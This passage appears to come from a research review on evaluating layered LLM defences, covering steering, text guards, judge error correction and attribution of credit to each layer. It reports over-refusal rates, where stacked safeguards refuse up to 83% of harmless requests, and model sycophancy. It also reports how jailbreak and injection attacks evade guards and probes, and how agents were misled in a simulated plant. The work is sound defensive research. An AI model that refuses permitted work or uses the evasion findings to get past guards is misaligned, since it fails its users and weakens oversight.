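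Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, including an 8B guard model but no activation steering. Where the data could resolve a difference, estimates based on testing each safeguard alone understated how many attacks got through the full stack. Differences in how readily the undefended model complied with each request accounted for 71% of the association between the safeguards other than the guard model.

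How much the guard added depended heavily on the attack. Against a genetic search that assembled prompts from stock sentences, it cut attack success from 74% to 3%. A second attack, in which a model rewrote its own prompts, got past the guard 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. A linear probe in the same stack separated harmful from harmless prompts well but blocked none of the prompts that the attack had optimised. The four-condition experiment uses fixed requests, so an operator who expects determined attackers should also attack the assembled system.

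### False alarms accumulate

Suppose steering makes the model refuse 3% of harmless requests, and the guard blocks 2% of harmless requests when tested on the unsteered model. If the two kinds of error are independent, users lose

1 − 0.97 × 0.98 = 4.9%

of the answers they should have received. The total could be as low as 3%, if the guard's false alarms all fall on requests that the steered model refuses anyway, or as high as 5%, if none do. Even this range assumes that steering doesn't change the guard's verdict on the other answers.

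Real stacks can refuse many more harmless requests than you would expect from the sum. Alotaibi and Ahmed set each safeguard with an adjustable threshold to block 1% of ordinary instructions. On over-refusal tests, the full stack refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with the 60% predicted from their single-layer results.

In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) recommend measuring attackers and ordinary users separately, over whole sessions. An attacker needs only one successful attempt, and a single needless block can spoil an ordinary user's session. The table applies this approach to the invented example, assuming ten independent messages per session and rounding needless refusals to 5% when both layers are on.

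| | Guard only | Steering and guard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer per attack | 2% | 0.8% |
| Attackers who fail all ten times | 82% | 92% |
| Needless refusal per harmless request | 2% | 5% |
| Users with no needless refusal in ten requests | 82% | 60% |

Pfister and colleagues combine security Q and utility R into one score, (1 − λ)Q + λR, where λ is the weight on utility. With these numbers, adding steering is worthwhile only if the operator gives security slightly more than twice the weight of utility. They suggest comparing the length of answers with and without the defence to detect damage that doesn't show up as refusals.

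*CounterSteer* compares defences against injected instructions by running an agent on clean and attacked tasks, each with and without a defence. A filter called PIGuard, which deletes suspicious tool output, cut successful attacks on one model from 46.6% to 1.1%. But it also deleted 56% of harmless tool messages, and the agent's success on clean tasks fell to 58% of its usual level. Another filter, PromptGuard-2, didn't reduce success on clean tasks, but it only lowered attack success from 10% to 5.6% on a different model. Both filters read inputs, and the paper tests them as alternatives to steering, not together with it.

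### How a change in the judge can look like an effect of steering

If a judge replaces the human labels, steering can appear to change the model's behaviour when it has only changed the judge's error rates. For a true harmful rate θ, a miss rate m and a false-alarm rate f, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a relation equivalent to

observed rate = (1 − m)θ + f(1 − θ)

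Suppose 10% of answers are truly harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% (m = 0.10) and a specificity of 97% (f = 0.03). The observed rate is 9% + 2.7% = 11.7%. Now suppose steering leaves the harmful rate at 10% but makes the answers odd enough that specificity falls to 80%. The observed rate becomes 9% + 18% = 27%, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that steering more than doubled the harmful rate.

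Automatic checkers make new kinds of error on steered text. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) describes a checker that counted past-tense verbs and treated their absence as present tense. At α = 5, some answers were in the future tense, so the checker recorded them as following the system's instruction.

*Genesis Steering* (2026) reports judge labels at several steering strengths for a model steered towards compliance with harmful requests. At α = −6, the judge counted 81% of answers as compliant, and 2% had degenerated. At α = −10, it still counted 78% as compliant although 91% had degenerated, so at least 69% of answers were both degenerate and labelled compliant. This problem would not have been visible in the labels from α = −6 alone. The paper excludes strengths at which more than 10% of answers degenerate.

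The judge should also be a different model from the guard. If one model does both jobs with the same prompt and threshold, the guard blocks everything the judge would have flagged, so measured harm is zero in both guarded conditions no matter how many harmful outputs get through.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Solving the relation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978:

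θ = (observed rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

The corrected rate for the unsteered answers is (0.117 − 0.03) / 0.87 = 10%. For the steered answers, using the new false-alarm rate, it is (0.27 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 10%, so the false effect disappears. A researcher who reused the unsteered error rates for the steered answers would get (0.27 − 0.03) / 0.87 = 27.6%, which is no better than the uncorrected 27%.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to study peer reviews. It calls the transfer of error rates to one kind of comparison "a plausible but untested assumption". That assumption is less plausible for steered text, because Wan and colleagues found evaluators whose error rates must have changed after an edit to the activations. Error rates can also vary from answer to answer within one condition. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted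 Sampling* (2026) shows that the correction goes wrong if riskier items are harder to label and the calibration sample doesn't contain them in the right proportion.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a weak judge makes the correction unstable because the denominator is small. At the error rates that Wan and colleagues measured for OpenAI's moderation endpoint, the denominator is about 0.23, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of more than four points in the corrected rate.

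If a judge flags nothing, its count can't be corrected for the failures it missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a batch from agents handling transactions in production in which the judge flagged no failures. The paper concludes that when a judge misses most failures, a rate near zero doesn't show how many there were. The same applies when a guard flags little or nothing and an operator takes this as evidence that the steering works.

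The error rates are estimates, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that takes this into account. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes an alternative, PPI++, which takes the harmful rate in a human-labelled sample and adjusts it based on the difference between the judge's rate on all the answers and its rate on that sample. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error for a true rate of 10%, assuming 1,000 judged answers and 200 others, chosen at random and labelled by both people and the judge.

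| Method | False-alarm rate 3% | False-alarm rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±4.2 points | ±4.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±3.8 points | ±8.7 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.8 points | ±3.8 points |

With the worse judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a less precise estimate than the 200 human labels alone. The correction does let a researcher reuse the judge's error rates for another model, but only if those rates haven't changed, and steering may change them. I would therefore use PPI++ with fresh human labels at each steering strength.

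Estimating the conditional catch rate takes more labels. If 8% of steered answers are harmful, a random sample of 200 contains about 16 harmful ones, and a catch rate of 90% measured on 16 answers has a margin of roughly 15 points. That sample is too small to tell whether the guard is above the break-even rate of 75%. Finding 100 harmful answers would take about 1,250 labels.

### The closest published experiments

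As of October 2026, no published study appears to have put a separate text guard behind a steered model and measured all four conditions. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) recommends supplementing external guards with defences inside the model. This design is reasonable, but it needs this kind of experiment to support it. Mitra's comparison of steering with and without a halt during the response would have been close to such an experiment, but the evaluation errors that undermined the other results affect it too. *Jailbreaking the Matrix* (2026) provides some evidence from an attack that steers a model from inside. The same model then checked its own answers, and one judge still counted 39.6% of attacks as successful, while another counted 29.7%.

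The nearest case with a final check is *ARGUS* (2025), which defends models against instructions that an attacker may have hidden in images, video or audio. A probe first checks for a hidden instruction, and if it detects one, the software steers the model towards the user's request. At the last token, a second probe reads the activations in a late layer. If the model still seems to be following the attacker, the software replaces the answer with a refusal. The table shows how often the model carried out the hidden instruction.

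| | No defence | Detection and steering | With the final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 25.1% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| Video | 28.2% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Audio | 12.6% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

On images, the final check caught about 98% of the attacks that survived steering and lowered the rate at which the model completed the user's request by only 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. This result is encouraging, but it isn't evidence about text guards because the check reads activations. *ARGUS* also never tests the final check without steering, so we can't tell how many more attacks the two stop together than the check would alone. Steering clearly helps the model complete the user's request under attack. On images, the model did so 46.3% of the time with the full defence and 30.9% with none, and a check that only blocks could not have produced that improvement.

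### The memory-gate study

The October 2026 study by Sharma and colleagues comes closest to a full factorial experiment, which tests every combination of its conditions. It covers four models, ten steering strengths, five ways of handling stored memories about the user, and three judges. Its gate filters the prompt rather than the output. A classifier reads the question and the memories, then keeps, rewrites or drops each memory before the model answers.

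Without steering, filtering with the gate lowered sycophancy on factual questions in all four models, and the reduction was statistically significant in 11 of the 12 model-judge pairings. Dropping every memory gave the lowest overall rates of sycophancy, but average accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B was then 13.5%, compared with 44.0% with the gate.

On Llama, the share of sycophantic answers fell further with mild steering away from sycophancy, from 35.8% to 31.3%, but the drop wasn't significant by McNemar's test. The test considers only the items whose label differs between the two conditions. Under the judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 14 answers stopped being sycophantic and 6 became sycophantic. Twenty tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 12% of the time. Under the other two judges, the splits were 15 to 6 and 10 to 7.

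This is weak evidence of a benefit, but the comparison used only 149 items, too few to provide good evidence that there is none. If DeepSeek's split reflects the true effect, a study would need about 360 items to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Sharma and colleagues had already generated answers to 900 relevant items in each condition, so judging the rest might settle the question.

The effect of steering may depend on the gate. By Gemini 3.7 Flash's scores, the same steering raised Llama's sycophancy on factual questions by 8.2 points without the gate (p = 0.004) but lowered it with the gate. However, the study made 600 comparisons between negative steering and no steering, and chance alone would produce about two p-values that small.

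The judges disagreed by up to 45 points. In one set of answers from Phi-3.5 Mini, DeepSeek labeled 6.7% sycophantic and GPT-4o-mini labeled 35.3%. Some of GPT-4o-mini's labels also contradict each other. One answer said that camels' humps mostly store fat and that it is a misconception that they store water, but GPT-4o-mini marked it both as correct and as endorsing the misconception. It gave this pair of labels to 11.6% of factual answers, while the other judges almost never did. The curves of sycophancy against steering strength had similar shapes under all three judges, so comparisons between results from the same judge are safer than any single percentage.

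DeepSeek ran the gate and was also one of the three judges. If it misjudges a belief when filtering the memories, it might make the same mistake when scoring the answer. This overlap probably doesn't explain the gate's benefit, which also appeared under the other two judges.

### The same defence on different models

A guard's benefit may also depend on the model it protects, and the guard could even make things worse. In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) simulated the control room of a nuclear power plant, with five language-model agents as the operators and an attacker sending them messages. An attack succeeded if the simulated plant lost a critical safety function, so the results don't depend on a judge. The defence was ten rules on what the agents could do, such as requiring two of them to approve an important action.

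The stack lowered attack success from 27.1% to 20.2% when GPT-5.4-mini played the operators, but attack success rose from 36.4% to 38.5% when Claude Haiku 4.5 played them. The 2.1-point rise is well within what chance could produce, since each rate comes from fewer than 300 sessions.

With the rules on and the plant starting in its normal state, adding another layer, a safety advisor, cut attack success from 20.8% to 1.4% for GPT-5.4-mini and raised it from 33.3% to 43.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The rise could again be chance, with 72 sessions per rate, but chance is a less likely explanation for the difference between the two models. The advisor ran on the same model as the operators, and in the logs Claude's advisor approved many requests from impostors that GPT's advisor vetoed. The researchers used a single random seed and advise repeating the experiment before relying on the largest differences.

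These results show why an operator shouldn't assume that a benefit measured on one model will carry over to another, although none of these layers was a text guard and none of the models was steered. A steered model may differ from its unsteered version in ways that affect how well the guard works.

### Which layer prevented the harm

An overall attack success rate can't show which layer stopped an attack. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, records all traffic between an agent and its language model at a gateway, then sorts each attack into one of four classes:

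- A: the model refuses or does only the harmless part of the task
- B: the model starts the harmful task and then stops by itself
- C: the model goes ahead, but a control in the agent software blocks the action
- D: nothing stops the attack

The share in class D is the usual attack success rate. A high share in class C means that the agent's controls are stopping attacks that the model failed to stop.

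An operator could adapt this to a steered model by saving each answer before the guard acts. In the invented example with 1,000 harmful requests, the steered model gives no harmful answer to 920, the guard blocks 72 harmful answers, and 8 get through. But the unsteered model would have given no harmful answer to 800, so steering accounts for at most 120.

Even the figure of 120 is misleading if the operator already has a guard, because the guard would have caught most of those answers. The table shows how many answers each layer prevents alone and how many more it prevents when added to the other.

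| | Prevented alone | Added to the other layer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 120 | 12 | 66 |
| Guard | 180 | 72 | 126 |

The averages add up to 192, the total reduction from 200 to 8. Game theorists call this way of dividing credit the Shapley value. The middle column is the relevant one for deciding whether to add or remove a layer.

To tell whether steering changed the outcome for a particular request, the researcher should generate several answers with steering and several without. Otherwise the researcher may credit steering when the model just happened to write a harmful answer without it and a safe one with it. In a live system, the operator has to generate the unsteered answers in the background for a small random share of requests and run the guard on them, without delivering them to users.
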